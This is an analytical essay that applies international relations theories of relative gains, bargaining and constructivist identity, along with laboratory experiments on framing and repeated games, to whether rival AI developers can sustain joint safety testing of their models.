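Joseph Grieco, a realist, argues in *Anarchy and the limits of cooperation* (1988) that states worry about cheating and also about relative gains, or how much they gain compared with a partner. He quotes Kenneth Waltz's warning that if two states split a gain two to one, the state with the larger share may use it to damage or destroy the other. A state may therefore refuse an agreement even if it expects everyone to keep it.

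Grieco expresses the worry in a formula:

*U* = *V* − *k*(*W* − *V*)

Here *U* is the value a state places on an outcome, *V* is its own payoff, *W* is its partner's payoff, and *k* is the positive weight it gives to the gap between the two payoffs. In the previous section's stag hunt, mutual testing and mutual skipping keep their values of 4 and 2 because they leave no gap. The value of exploiting the rival rises from 3 to 3 + 3*k*, and the value of being exploited falls from 0 to −3*k*.

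| *k* | Exploiting the rival | Being exploited | Trust threshold | Game |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | 0 | 0.67 | Stag hunt |
| 0.1 | 3.3 | −0.3 | 0.77 | Stag hunt |
| 0.2 | 3.6 | −0.6 | 0.87 | Stag hunt |
| 0.5 | 4.5 | −1.5 | None | Prisoner's dilemma |

With these payoffs, the trust threshold is two-thirds plus *k*. Once *k* exceeds one-third, exploiting the rival is worth more than mutual testing, and no amount of trust makes testing the better choice in a single round. Repeated rounds can still support cooperation, but the companies must be more patient as *k* rises. The minimum discount factor is 0.5 when *k* is 1 and about 0.71 when *k* is 2.

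Unequal gains from an honest agreement create a different problem. Suppose that mutual testing gives the rival 5 and the company only 3, perhaps because the rival's staff learn more from the tests. The company values this outcome at 3 − 2*k*, so it prefers that nobody test if *k* is above one-half. Better monitoring doesn't help, because nobody is cheating. A transfer of 1 from the rival to the company would help by evening out the gains at 4 each.

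States have made such transfers. Grieco notes that Italy and Ireland received special subsidies to attract them to the European Monetary System. Sweden offered most of the money for a Nordic development bank that would largely have supported Norwegian industry. Developers could similarly give a weaker partner more of the testers' time or pay its costs.

### Powell's and Snidal's replies

The game theorists Robert Powell and Duncan Snidal answered Grieco in 1991. In Powell's model, states care only about their own gains, but a state that gains more today may be able to use its advantage in a war tomorrow. The other state therefore refuses unequal deals when the losses from fighting would be low enough to make war a real option, and accepts them when the losses would be too high, although its preferences are the same in both cases. Powell later suggested that Grieco's formula could be read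 as a reduced form, a shorthand for calculations that a fuller model would include explicitly, though he doubted that Grieco read it that way.

In a commercial version, a developer cares only about its own profits but thinks a rival that pulls ahead may later take its customers, staff or chip supply. It sees a one-in-two chance that the rival can do this, in which case the developer would lose one point for every point of today's gap. It expects a lead of its own to be worth as much. It will then act as if *k* were 0.5, and the stag hunt becomes a prisoner's dilemma. If the chance falls to one in five, *k* falls to 0.2 and the game is a stag hunt again.

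Snidal accepted that relative gains can block cooperation between two rivals, but argued that they matter much less when the underlying game isn't already a prisoner's dilemma, and even less when there are more competitors. The first part of his argument depends on how tempting exploitation is to begin with. In the stag hunt above, exploiting the rival is worth nearly as much as mutual testing, so a modest *k* is enough to change the game. If exploitation brought 2 instead of 3, *k* would have to exceed 1.

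The number of developers has a stronger effect. Suppose a third developer stays out of the testing arrangement and earns 2, and each company compares itself with the average of its rivals. Mutual testing is now worth 4 + *k* to each partner, because both pull ahead of the outsider, while exploiting the partner is worth 3 + 2*k*. Exploitation therefore pays only if *k* is above 1. With two outsiders, *k* must be above 3, and with three, exploitation doesn't pay at any value of *k*. But a company that compares itself only with its closest competitor has the same incentives as in the two-player game, however many other developers there are.

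In *The Relative-Gains Problem for International Cooperation* (Grieco, Powell and Snidal, 1993), Grieco objected that Snidal's assumptions let him avoid the realist case instead of confronting it. Grieco found Powell's model constructive, but thought it left out other reasons why states are sensitive to gaps in gains.

### Is *k* an interest?

If *k* is an interest, developers with a high *k* may have to change what they want before they can cooperate. Corrected beliefs or outside incentives could lower *k* if it instead reflects developers' circumstances.

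Grieco attributes states' concern about relative gains mostly to their circumstances. He calls states "defensive positionalists" because they fear others will gain strength, whether or not they want to be first themselves. He also expects their sensitivity to gaps in gains to depend on the context. Keohane thought relative gains would obstruct cooperation only where states pursue things like status, which is closer to an interest than a circumstance. Niou and Ordeshook (1994), in *Less Filling, Tastes Great*, consider the dispute secondary. In their view, whether states seem to pursue relative or absolute gains results from the equilibrium they are in, meaning the pattern of conduct that each finds best given what the others do.

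For AI developers, *k* could have any of these origins. A company may believe that a small lead will become permanent. If that belief is mistaken, evidence that followers catch up would lower *k*. If it is correct, for example because the leader could control the supply of chips, a rule guaranteeing access to chips could lower *k*, but better information could not. Or the founders may simply want to be first. Neither evidence nor a chip-access rule would remove that wish, although a large enough penalty could outweigh it.

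The trade talks that realists have studied offer little evidence that governments care strongly about relative gains for their own sake. Fearon (1998), in *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation*, reviews work by Grieco and Michael Mastanduno on negotiations involving the United States, the European Community and Japan. All three bargained hard for advantage, but Fearon finds little sign that they mainly feared military threats or economic extortion by a partner that had gained more. He adds that a government worried about the long-run welfare of its high-technology firms, in industries where early growth brings later advantages, is worried about its own gains. Much of the rivalry between AI developers may be similar, since a company can want a lead today for the revenue it will bring, without caring about rank.

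### Agreements that ask for little

States generally keep their international agreements, and enforcement seems to have played little part in this. In 1996, George Downs, David Rocke and Peter Barsoom questioned whether this record supports Keohane's theory. States choose how deep an agreement goes, meaning how far it requires them to depart from what they would have done anyway. If they agree only to what they expect to be able to enforce, compliance will be high even where cooperation achieves very little.

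The previous section's repeated prisoner's dilemma, with its payoffs of 3, 5 and 1, shows how this can happen. Two companies with a discount factor of 0.4 cannot sustain full testing, which requires at least 0.5. They might still agree on lighter tests, with a payoff of 2 for mutual compliance and 2.5 for cheating, because these require a discount factor of only about 0.33. An observer would then count no breaches, but the companies would gain only half as much over mutual skipping as they would from full testing.

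To judge a safety agreement, an observer should compare what the companies do with what they would have done without it. If a company promises to run tests it already runs, it can comply without changing its behavior, so outsiders can't tell from its compliance whether it would keep a harder promise.

A shallow agreement doesn't prove that enforcement was the obstacle to a deeper one. Fearon points out that leaders who give up large benefits because they can't enforce a deal should be unhappy about it and look for better monitoring. Downs and his co-authors showed that arms agreements did little to change American and Soviet policy, but not that leaders on either side felt they were losing large benefits because of enforcement problems. Similarly, AI developers that want deeper cooperation but fear cheating have reason to propose inspectors and audits. Developers that propose neither may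 be satisfied with a shallow agreement, or may be unable to agree on the terms of a deeper one.

### Fighting over the terms

Disagreement over terms can stop cooperation even when everyone wants an agreement and nobody expects cheating. Stephen Krasner argued in 1991, in a study of global communications, that this problem is more common between states than the problem of cheating. He modelled it with a game called the Battle of the Sexes. Suppose two developers want a common set of safety tests, but each would prefer its own. If both adopt the first company's tests, it gets 4 and the other gets 3. If both adopt the second company's, the payoffs are reversed. If each insists on its own tests, both get 1. Once they share a standard, neither has a reason to abandon it, but better information won't settle whose standard it should be. OpenAI and Anthropic's public disagreement over how to measure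 capabilities is partly a dispute of this sort.

Fearon thinks states usually face both problems in turn, so it is a mistake to ask which one they face. They bargain over which agreement to make, and then have to enforce it. Each side's expectations about enforcement affect how it bargains. States have little reason to negotiate seriously if neither side expects an agreement to hold, but they may bargain for a long time over the terms of one that both expect to last for decades.

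Patience therefore has two opposite effects. It helps companies to keep an agreement, as the previous section showed, but it can also delay their reaching one. Fearon models the bargaining as a war of attrition, in which each side waits for the other to concede the better of two deals. In equilibria where delay is possible, and neither side concedes at the outset, the expected wait is

(*x* − *y*) / (*r*[1 + *c*₁ + *c*₂ − (*x* − *y*)])

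where *x* − *y* is the difference between the two deals, *c*₁ and *c*₂ are what each side loses per year without a deal, and *r* is the rate at which both discount the future. In Fearon's example the difference is 1, each side loses 5 a year, and *r* is 10 per cent. The expected wait is then one year, and the chance of agreement within a year is 63 per cent. If both sides are more patient and *r* is 5 per cent, the expected wait doubles to two years and the chance falls to 39 per cent.

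The model allows only two possible deals, and Fearon acknowledges that the result is less certain when the parties can split the difference. But trade negotiations do show the pattern. In the 1960s, governments made the concessions that completed the Kennedy Round only when the American negotiators' authority was about to expire. In the Uruguay Round, the United States and the European Community let similar deadlines pass, each waiting for the other to give way on farm subsidies. Governments fought over the terms in both rounds because they expected to be bound by them, and this was a greater difficulty than cheating.

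This suggests that developers should find a one-year trial of cross-testing easier to negotiate than a permanent standards body, although they would have less reason to comply as the trial neared its end. The risk of exclusion can speed up talks among several parties. When Britain held out during negotiations on the European single market, France and Germany raised the prospect of going ahead without it. Two developers could put similar pressure on a third if their agreement would be worth having without the third.

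### What has to change

Jervis's *Realism, Neoliberalism, and Cooperation* (1999) argues that realists and neoliberals disagree mainly about how much conflict is unnecessary, given what states want. Neoliberals, whose school Keohane's theory helped to found, think much of it is. They think better information and well-designed institutions can increase cooperation by changing states' preferences over strategies.

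Offensive realists, who think that states seek security through superior power, see little room for more cooperation unless states' goals or circumstances change. Defensive realists think that states which want only security can sometimes reassure one another. In those cases, they agree with neoliberals that new strategies may be enough. Where one state wants to expand, defensive realists expect conflict to continue until its preferences over outcomes change or other states deter it.

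The two schools also differ about institutions. Realists mostly regard them as tools that states create when they already want what the institution will do. On that view, founding a standards body can't make companies want safety if they don't already. Neoliberals agree that institutions serve their members' interests, but think that states often miss possible gains because nobody has built the institution that would secure them. When a developer turns down shared testing, a neoliberal would look for missing information or a badly designed agreement, while an offensive realist would suspect that the company had understood its position correctly.

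### Companies are not states

Much of this reasoning applies to AI developers. Only a few are at the frontier, each knows less about its rivals' conduct than it would like, and none can write a contract that covers every future model. Like two governments, two developers can both want to avoid accidents but disagree about who should bear the burden of avoiding them.

The most obvious difference between companies and states is that courts can enforce contracts between companies. In the prisoner's dilemma above, a company gains 2 by cheating on a rival that tests. If a contract made the cheating company pay damages of more than 2, it would do better to test honestly when its rival does, even in a single round. This would allow deeper agreements than Downs, Rocke and Barsoom would expect between states, but only where a court could identify a breach. A judge can establish whether a company granted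 access on the agreed date, but would struggle to decide whether it cooperated fully with the testers. Courts can also prevent cooperation, as the antitrust suits against developers show.

The law has mixed effects on how much companies worry about relative gains. A company that falls behind doesn't have to fear invasion, and competition law limits what a dominant rival may do to it. But taking a rival's customers until it goes bankrupt is legal, and companies disappear far more often than states do. A developer running out of money also has little reason to value future rounds, so the threat of losing its partners' cooperation may not restrain it. It may even sell itself to a rival. A merger removes the conflict of interest between the two companies, but the remaining developers then face a larger competitor whose new owners may care less about old promises.

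A company can also invest in a rival, as Google has in Anthropic. If one company in the stag hunt owned a tenth of its rival and counted a tenth of the rival's payoff as its own, its trust threshold would fall from 0.67 to 0.58, while the rival's would stay the same. The owner doesn't need to care about the rival for its own sake, because the investment changes how much each outcome is worth to it financially.

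Staff move between developers much more easily than officials move between governments. They know how their former employers run tests, which makes a long-running breach harder to hide but also makes secrets harder to protect. Keohane notes that an organisation may not act on its interests if the people within it have different ones. Engineers who care about safety and could easily work for a competitor can threaten to leave a company that stops testing. If enough of them are hard to replace, the company may keep testing to retain them, even if its leaders would prefer to stop.

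## The constructivist argument that interests must change

Patience, monitoring, contracts and pressure from staff keep a developer cooperating only while cooperation best serves its existing interests. Constructivists think that rivals' interests can change, and some doubt that cooperation will last unless they do.

Jervis (1988), who used game theory himself, made part of the constructivists' complaint in *Realism, Game Theory, and Cooperation*. He objected that game theory takes preferences as given. It doesn't establish how often states really face a prisoner's dilemma, or explain how they came to have the preferences that create one. The examples in the previous sections also took preferences as given, assuming that exploiting a rival was worth 5 and mutual testing 3. If a company's founders prize exploitation because they have spent years describing the rival as a menace, those payoffs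 leave out much of the explanation for their choices.

### From interaction to interests

Alexander Wendt has developed the fullest constructivist alternative. *Anarchy is what states make of it* (Wendt, 1992) starts from the principle that people act towards things according to what those things mean to them. American military power means something different to Canada than to Cuba, although both are much weaker neighbours. In *Social Theory of International Politics* (1999), Wendt adds that five North Korean nuclear weapons threaten the United States more than five hundred British ones. To explain the difference, one has to know how the states in each pair regard each other.

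Wendt then connects identities with interests, arguing that actors work out what they want partly from the roles they occupy rather than carrying a fixed list of wants from one situation to the next. A professor, for example, has an interest in teaching and research because the job consists of them. Similarly, an engineer may want a rival's model to be safe if she sees herself as a member of a safety profession, but may be pleased to find it flawed if she sees herself as her company's champion.

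Wendt argues that these identities arise from interaction. He imagines a first meeting with aliens, in which people will treat them as enemies if they arrive in a thousand spaceships and destroy New York, but will probably respond with a reassuring gesture if they come in one ship and seem to say that they come in peace. Each side interprets the other's gesture and responds, and after many rounds both have a settled idea of what they are to each other. Each also comes to see itself partly as the other treats it. The stronger side has more influence over the result because power, in a definition Wendt borrows from Karl Deutsch, is "the ability to afford not to learn". A developer with a large lead can keep treating a smaller one as a nuisance, while the smaller one has to adapt.

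A theory that takes interests as fixed can therefore explain why two rivals start to behave differently, but not how they stop being rivals. Wendt's example is Western Europe after the Cold War. If its states had cooperated only out of self-interest, the end of the Soviet threat could have led them to stop. He thought that four decades of cooperation might instead have given them a common identity, so that they were no longer the same states as in 1950. In *Collective Identity Formation and the International State*, Wendt (1994) makes the same point against both realists and institutionalists. Both take states' egoism as given and ask how to get them to cooperate, and he replies that this egoism is itself a hypothesis about world politics.

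A rationalist can accept the opening principle, since what a weapon means to a state depends on who the state believes would use it and why. But the rest of the argument is harder to establish, because a new belief can look like a new identity. Game theorists often assume that players are unsure of one another's "type", for example whether a rival is the sort that keeps agreements. Suppose several honest rounds of cross-testing convince a developer that its rival keeps agreements. The developer's staff may begin to call the rival a partner, even though the developer's interests have not changed.

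Wendt grants much of this. He says that in both approaches, actors can learn from each other's conduct and see themselves through each other's eyes, something enemies do as much as friends. The approaches differ over whether such learning can also change what actors want, which he calls an empirical question. In 2002 he and James Fearon, a rationalist, argued that the two approaches overlap considerably and work best as tools for different questions. If they are right, a developer's conduct may fit both accounts, and only evidence about its motives can show whether its interests have changed.

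The claim that identities come from interaction is weaker than the claim that they affect interests. Wendt concedes that domestic politics may shape a state's identity more than its dealings with other states do, and that if so, it is reasonable to treat the state's interests as fixed when studying those dealings. A developer's equivalent of domestic politics includes its founders, investors, staff and charter, which together may shape its identity more than a few weeks of joint testing each year would.

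### Enemies, rivals and friends

Wendt describes three cultures that can exist among states with no government above them. He names them after the philosophers Hobbes, Locke and Kant, and bases each on a single role. The last column below extends his definitions to companies.

| Role | How states in this role treat each other | Equivalent among developers |
|---|---|---|
| Enemy (Hobbesian) | Neither accepts the other's right to exist, and only weakness or outside force limits their violence | Each tries to put the other out of business and expects the same |
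| Rival (Lockean) | Each accepts the other's existence but may use force to get its way | Each competes hard but accepts the other as a lasting competitor |
| Friend (Kantian) | They settle disputes without force and defend each other against outsiders | They don't exploit each other's safety problems, and they help to fix them |

Friends differ from allies in how long they expect the relationship to last. Allies know they may become opponents again, so each must treat the other's strength as a possible threat. Two developers that cooperate only until Congress passes a particular law are allies in this sense.

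The role affects how a company interprets a request to test its model. According to Wendt, a state that faces an enemy assumes the worst, gives little weight to the future, watches relative strength closely and prepares to strike first. In the earlier models, this corresponds to a low estimate of the other's cooperation, a low discount factor and a high concern for relative gains. A developer facing an enemy would see a request for access as spying, and would publish any flaw it found in the enemy's model at once, before the enemy could do the same to it. A rival would bargain over what the testers could see, and a friend would report the flaw privately and offer engineers to help.

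Wendt also limits friendship to security and expects friends to keep quarrelling about other matters. Friendship is specific to a relationship, so Germany can identify with France's security without identifying with Brazil's. Developers could therefore be friends in dealing with catastrophic flaws and remain rivals over prices and customers, where antitrust law already requires them to compete.

### Three reasons for keeping a norm

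In *Three cultures of anarchy*, Wendt distinguishes three reasons why actors may follow the norms of any of these cultures: someone forces them to, it serves their interests, or they consider the norms legitimate. He treats these as three degrees of internalisation, meaning how far an actor has made the norm its own. A developer might admit outside testers because a regulator would otherwise block its release, because customers pay more for tested models, or because it thinks releasing an untested model is wrong. The norm has changed what the company wants only in the last case.

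Any of the three reasons can support any of the three roles, which gives nine combinations. States can act as friends under pressure, for example, or be sincerely attached to enmity. Wendt mentions the common explanation that American foreign policy drifted after the Cold War because the United States had lost an enemy that helped define it. A developer that saw itself mainly as the safe alternative to a reckless competitor could likewise lose part of its identity if the competitor became safe. Deeply held norms make a relationship harder to change, whether it is good or bad. Cooperation between two companies doesn't show how deeply they accept the norm, since they could be cooperating under pressure.

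Wendt's claim about stability follows from the three degrees. Actors that comply because of force or gain stop complying when the force or gain ends. He compares friendship between egoists to a hat they try on each morning, and he doubts that a culture can last if its members keep recalculating whether it suits them. An actor that considers the norm legitimate will defend it even if it loses something by doing so.

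He also expects few reversals after states have internalised a more cooperative culture, just as democracies seldom take the vote away from people who have it. But he makes an exception for large shocks, such as an invasion or a revolution inside a member state. A developer can face similar shocks when it changes owners, replaces its chief executive or runs short of money. These events are common enough in a young industry that the comparison with voting rights seems optimistic.

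### Can calculation be stable?

Wendt accepts that egoists can sustain cooperation if they are few, value the future and have institutions that reduce uncertainty. His claim about stability must therefore be that cooperation should survive more strain if the partners have come to share an interest than if they remain egoists.

We can check this with the repeated prisoner's dilemma from the earlier sections, using the same payoffs and conditional plan. Suppose testing becomes more expensive for any company that does it, and some companies count part of their rival's payoff as their own.

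| Share of the rival's payoff that each company counts as its own | Discount factor | Largest extra cost at which both keep testing |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.8 | 1.20 |
| One-fifth | 0.8 | 1.41 |
| One-half | 0.8 | 1.64 |
| None | 0.95 | 1.80 |

Caring about the rival makes cooperation more stable if everything else stays the same. But two patient egoists can keep cooperating through a larger rise in costs than two less patient companies that each give the other's payoff half the weight of their own. If the extra cost is more than 2, both companies are worse off when both test than when both skip testing, and caring about each other gives them no reason to continue.

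Moderate concern for the rival also doesn't remove the need for reciprocity. In a single round at the original cost, a company does better by testing, whatever the rival does, only if it counts more than two-thirds of the rival's payoff as its own. Few companies are likely to care that much about a competitor. Wendt himself says identification with others is rarely total, even among individuals.

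A company that considers a norm legitimate may think that skipping the tests is wrong, without caring about its rival at all. If avoiding that wrong is worth more than 2 to the company, it will run the tests no matter what its rival does. A fine of the same size would have the same effect on its choice, but only if someone detected the breach and collected the money, whereas the norm works without monitoring.

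The best argument for changed interests is that much of shared testing is hard to observe. A developer's staff decide how hard to try when they test a rival's model, how fully to explain their methods, and whether to mention a flaw in their own model that the rival's testers missed. Cooperation is harder to sustain when breaches are detected slowly, and if nobody can ever discover a breach, even very patient developers won't be deterred from it. Self-interest can support the visible parts of an agreement, such as granting access on time, but the hidden parts need either better monitoring or people who would do them properly without it. Wendt's argument is therefore wrong if it claims that all lasting cooperation requires new interests, but it still holds for conduct that partners and officials can't check.

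### What joint testing might do to the people involved

A company's interests can change only if the people who run it or work for it change their minds, replace one another or adopt new rules. In 2001 the political scientist Alastair Iain Johnston complained that constructivists treated socialisation as central but had mostly not examined how it works. He concentrated on persuasion, in which people come to agree with a view, and social influence, in which they conform to win approval or avoid embarrassment and may privately disagree. Sam Altman's quick promise to match the access that Anthropic had offered to evaluators could be an example of social influence, although commercial motives would also explain it.

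The best size for a group depends on which of these processes is at work. Theories of collective action usually favour small groups because members can watch each other more easily. Social influence may work better in a large group, where more people can praise or shame a company. Persuasion suits small groups that meet often and in private. Jeffrey Checkel adds that it works best on newcomers with few settled views, in settings shielded from politics. A cross-test between two companies therefore seems better suited to changing minds, while an industry body that publishes each member's record could put more pressure on companies through their reputations.

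Checkel's *International Institutions and Socialization in Europe* (2005) distinguishes role-playing from full acceptance. Officials who join a European committee may learn to behave as its members expect without asking themselves whether they agree. They fully accept the committee's norms when they come to think those norms are right. Jervis cites work by the psychologist Daryl Bem suggesting that role-playing might lead to acceptance, because people often infer what they want from what they have been doing. An engineer who has discreetly reported a rival's flaws for two years may conclude that she cares about the rival's safety. But research on European officials found that their attitudes often owed more to their careers at home than to their time in European institutions.

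Thomas Risse, drawing on the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, described in 2000 how people also sometimes argue to find out what is true or right, and are willing to change their position if someone else has the better case. This requires them to treat each other as equals, share some common ground and see the matter from the other side. Engineers with similar training, looking at the same test results, meet these conditions better than chief executives negotiating in front of investors. However, two teams can settle by argument whether a test is valid without changing what either company wants.

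In 1998, Martha Finnemore and Kathryn Sikkink described a "norm life cycle" through which norms spread across a whole community. First, committed advocates, whom they call norm entrepreneurs, persuade a critical mass of states. Others then follow in a cascade, largely because they want to look legitimate and be well regarded. Finally, laws and professional training help make the norm so familiar that people stop debating it. Finnemore and Sikkink observed that the tipping point rarely comes before a third of states have adopted a norm, and that some states matter more than others because the norm can't achieve its purpose without them. A third of the six companies that signed the White House Accord would be only two, but if the developer with the most capable model stayed out, the other five might have trouble sustaining the norm.

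Finnemore and Sikkink also point out that norm entrepreneurs can be highly calculating about how to change what other people want, so the same campaign can involve both strategy and sincere conversion.

Each mechanism leads to different expectations about the people involved in cross-testing.

| Mechanism | Engineers who run the tests | Executives who authorise them |
|---|---|---|
| Persuasion | Come to share the rival's view of which results are dangerous | Change release rules after private talks with people they trust |
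| Social influence | Work most carefully when their peers will see the results | Match a rival's public promise, then lose interest when attention fades |
| Role-playing | Follow the joint team's routine without weighing each case | Do what people expect of a responsible developer until a decision becomes very expensive |
| Full acceptance | Report flaws that the rival would never have found | Accept delays that no customer or official would notice |
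| Argument | Concede technical points that count against their own model | Apply to their own models the standards they urge on others |
| Norm life cycle | Arrive from university assuming that outside testing is part of the job | Stop asking for a business case for it |

Most of these mechanisms should affect engineers before executives, because engineers would meet their counterparts more often and answer less directly to investors. A company could employ many engineers who identify with an industry-wide safety community while its leaders still judge cooperation by what the company gains from it. The engineers' attitudes would affect how well the company tested its models, but its leaders could still decide to stop testing.

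### Talking a race into existence

If interaction forms identities, the way people describe companies may also help to form those companies' identities. Wendt calls power politics a self-fulfilling prophecy. A state that expects hostility arms itself, its neighbour feels threatened and does the same, and each then has evidence that it was right. Askell and colleagues briefly make a similar argument about AI when they warn that treating companies as pure profit-seekers can help to make them so.

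In 2018, Stephen Cave and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh similarly argued that talk of an AI race is dangerous even if no race exists, because it encourages developers to cut corners, discourages careful public discussion and may start a real race. In a 2025 paper, Ó hÉigeartaigh argued that there was little evidence that China was racing to build superintelligence, and that American talk of such a race could help cause it. Both papers are mainly about competition between states, but companies use the same language to justify moving fast.

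A prophecy of this kind can fulfil itself without changing anyone's interests. Suppose two companies in the earlier stag hunt, where the trust threshold is two-thirds, each think the other is 80 per cent likely to test, and a year of headlines about a race lowers both estimates to 60 per cent. Both stop testing, and each takes the other's decision as proof that the headlines were right.

Talk may also change what companies want. A developer that presents itself as the company that wins will attract recruits who enjoy winning, and may promote them. It then cares more about relative gains, even if its estimate of the rival stays the same. Convincing evidence that the rival still tests could quickly restore cooperation if the company had only come to doubt its rival, but a company whose interests have changed would probably have to change whom it hires and what it rewards.

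Even if developers describe their competition in friendlier language, the company that releases first may still earn more, and chips may still be scarce. Wendt accepts that those who ignore reality suffer for it. He also takes seriously the realist argument that "one predator will best a hundred pacifists", because a single aggressive state can force the others to defend themselves. Whether they do so together depends on how far they already identified with one another when the aggressor appeared. On this reasoning, developers that want to withstand a reckless newcomer should build trust before it arrives.

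### Friends against outsiders

A shared identity doesn't necessarily benefit anyone outside the group. In Wendt's account, friends renounce violence against each other but fight as a team against third parties. Developers that regard one another as the responsible few could use safety standards to keep smaller competitors out. They could also agree to slow down in ways that benefit them more than their customers, as the antitrust plaintiffs allege they have done. American developers might grow closer by treating Chinese developers as a common enemy, which would make cross-border testing harder.

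Closeness can also make the tests less valuable. Testers who become friendly with their counterparts may be more willing to share a worrying result in private but more reluctant to publish it. The companies would have less to fear from cooperating, but the public would learn less. This danger grows with trust, so more socialisation won't fix it. Publication rules that the companies can't waive, or an evaluator that doesn't depend on them, would be more useful.

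### Conditions that companies may not meet

Wendt lists four conditions that favour a collective identity: interdependence, a common fate, similarity and self-restraint. He thinks one of the first three can be enough if actors also restrain themselves. Frontier AI developers are interdependent, since an accident at one company could drive customers away from the others. They face a common fate if a legislature responds to the accident with rules for the whole industry. They also resemble one another in their products and their staff's training, though Wendt warns that similar groups may exaggerate small differences to preserve their separate identities.

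Self-restraint is a greater problem. In Wendt's account, states identify with one another only if they don't fear that the others will exploit or absorb them. The law often allows companies to do both to each other. A contract can forbid a rival's testers to misuse what they see, but it can't guarantee that the rival will still want an independent partner in five years.

Because modern states rarely die, Wendt also leaves natural selection out of his account of how rivals become friends. Even weak and badly governed states survive, since other states recognise their sovereignty. A developer has no such protection. If a safety norm is expensive, the companies that sincerely accept it may lose money and disappear before it spreads, leaving only those that still act on calculations of their own advantage. The norm is more likely to last if it costs little compared with the companies' profits,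 or if the law imposes the same cost on every developer.

Outside incentives may therefore help to change interests as well as substitute for changing them. Wendt allows that states may start to treat each other well for selfish reasons and come to care about each other through long practice. By the same logic, a law requiring shared testing could protect companies that took the testing seriously while their staff got used to it. If the legislature later repealed the law, the companies' conduct would show how much of the habit remained.

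Constructivists have written little about AI companies. Their work on AI deals mostly with states, military norms and the description of AI development as a race. There seems to be no published study of whether cross-testing changes how the people involved see their rivals. Researchers could find out by interviewing testers before and after a joint exercise and comparing them with colleagues who took no part. They would learn even more from what the testers did when they found a flaw that nobody else was likely to discover.

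## Laboratory experiments on beliefs, framing and group identity

Many experimenters have measured how people's choices change when they see their partners differently, though in laboratories rather than at AI companies. An experimenter can keep a game's payoffs fixed while changing its name, what the players know about each other, or which group they belong to. If the players then choose differently, the payoffs can't explain the difference. It is harder to tell whether the change affected the players' beliefs or their interests, and only some experimenters have tried.

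### One game with two names

In the best-known experiment of this kind, Stanford undergraduates played several rounds of a prisoner's dilemma (Liberman, Samuels and Ross, 2004, *The name of the game*). Half played it as the Community Game and half as the Wall Street Game, with identical payoffs. About two-thirds cooperated in the first round of the Community Game, compared with about one-third in the Wall Street Game. The name again had a large effect when the researchers ran a Hebrew version with Israeli military pilots.

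People who knew the players failed to predict who would cooperate and who would defect, and they expected the game's name to matter far less than it did. A developer that judges a rival mainly by its reputation for caution could make the same mistake. But the players' reputations came from everyday life, whereas a rival's conduct in earlier cross-tests would show how it behaves in the same situation.

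Other names have had similar effects. *Spontaneous associations and label framing have similar effects* describes a 1974 experiment in which people cooperated more when they thought the game represented international negotiations than when they thought it represented economic bargaining.

### Wanting to cooperate or expecting others to

The Community label might make players want to cooperate, as constructivists would expect if it suggests the role of partner. Or it might only make them expect cooperation from others. Expectations don't affect the choice in a single round if players care only about their own payoffs, but many people dislike exploiting someone who has cooperated. Suppose guilt lowers the value of exploiting a partner from 5 to 2 in the earlier prisoner's dilemma, which had payoffs of 3, 0, 5 and 1. The player then faces a stag hunt with a trust threshold of one-half. A label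 that raises her estimate of the other's cooperation from 40 to 60 per cent would change her choice without changing what she wants.

*Social framing effects* (Ellingsen, Johannesson and colleagues, 2012) reports an experiment designed to separate the two explanations. When both players chose at the same time, they cooperated more in the Community Game than in the Stock Market Game. When they chose in turn, the difference vanished. The second player already knew the first player's move, so the game's name could not change her belief about it, but if the name made her want to cooperate, it should still have affected her choice. The difference also vanished when only one of the two players controlled her own move. Ellingsen and colleagues concluded that the name helps players coordinate, because each uses it to guess what the other will do.

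This is the best evidence that framing works through beliefs, but it rests on differences disappearing, which can also happen when an effect is too small to detect. Later results are more mixed. In *Social Framing Effects in Leadership* (2020), players contributed more when the game was called Wall Street than when it was called Community, even though they moved in turn. The effect disappeared once the researchers controlled for what players expected of others and what they thought others expected of them. This supports the belief explanation, but less strongly than a change in the design would, because people who have already decided to contribute may report optimistic expectations to match. The reversed direction of the effect suggests that nobody can be sure in advance how people will interpret a name.

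Bernold and colleagues (2023), in *Accounting for preferences and beliefs in social framing effects*, measured how much weight people gave to others' payoffs before asking them to contribute to a common pot. The names given to the game had mixed effects, but both preferences and beliefs predicted how much people contributed. So players' preferences can matter a great deal even where a label does little to change them.

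The distinction also blurs if people dislike letting others down. A player who learns that her partner is counting on her has only gained a belief, but defecting now feels worse to her. An engineer who knows that a rival's team trusts her to report its flaws might be in the same position.

Headlines about an AI race could make each AI company expect less cooperation from the other, or they could change what the companies want. These experiments give more support to the first, milder account.

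### Strangers who meet again

Repeated games give a purer test of cooperation without a common identity, because the players are usually anonymous to each other. In *Cooperation under the Shadow of the Future*, Dal Bó (2005) compared games in which a random rule decided whether play continued with games that had a known last round. The prospect of further play significantly reduced opportunism, by roughly the amount that theory predicts.

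Dal Bó and Fréchette (2011), in *The Evolution of Cooperation in Infinitely Repeated Games*, had students play many repeated games with changing partners. When the chance of another round was too low for cooperation to be an equilibrium, cooperation became rare as the students gained experience.

Players often failed to cooperate even where cooperation was an equilibrium. In half of the treatments, each round had a three-in-four chance of being followed by another. A player earned 50 points for exploiting a partner, 12 for being exploited and 25 for mutual defection. The reward for mutual cooperation varied. The thresholds below follow from these payoffs, for a player choosing between always defecting and cooperating until the partner defects.

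| Points for mutual cooperation | Lowest discount factor that allows cooperation | Trust threshold | Approximate share of cooperative choices |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32 | 0.72 | 0.81 | One-fifth |
| 40 | 0.40 | 0.27 | Three-fifths |
| 48 | 0.08 | 0.16 | Three-quarters |

Patient players could have sustained cooperation in all three cases, but in the first a player needed to be 81 per cent sure that a stranger would start by cooperating. *On the Determinants of Cooperation in Infinitely Repeated Games* (Dal Bó and Fréchette, 2016), a review of the field, pooled data from many experiments and likewise found that cooperation becomes common only when it is a good choice even for someone with serious doubts about the other player.

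In the earlier example of two companies, the trust threshold is 1 at the lowest discount factor that allows cooperation, so even slight doubt prevents it. Developers that design an agreement should therefore leave a wide margin above that minimum. Cooperation was also easier in the laboratory than in the industry in one respect, because most of these players saw immediately what their partners had done.

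### Talking before a stag hunt

None of those players could talk to each other. In 1992, Russell Cooper and colleagues showed that non-binding announcements can make a large difference in a stag hunt. The safe option gave a player 800 points whatever the other player did. The risky option gave 1,000 if both players chose it and nothing otherwise, so the trust threshold was 0.8. Without messages, pairs almost always ended up with the safe option. Both players took the risky option 53 per cent of the time when one could announce a choice beforehand, and 91 per cent of the time when both could.

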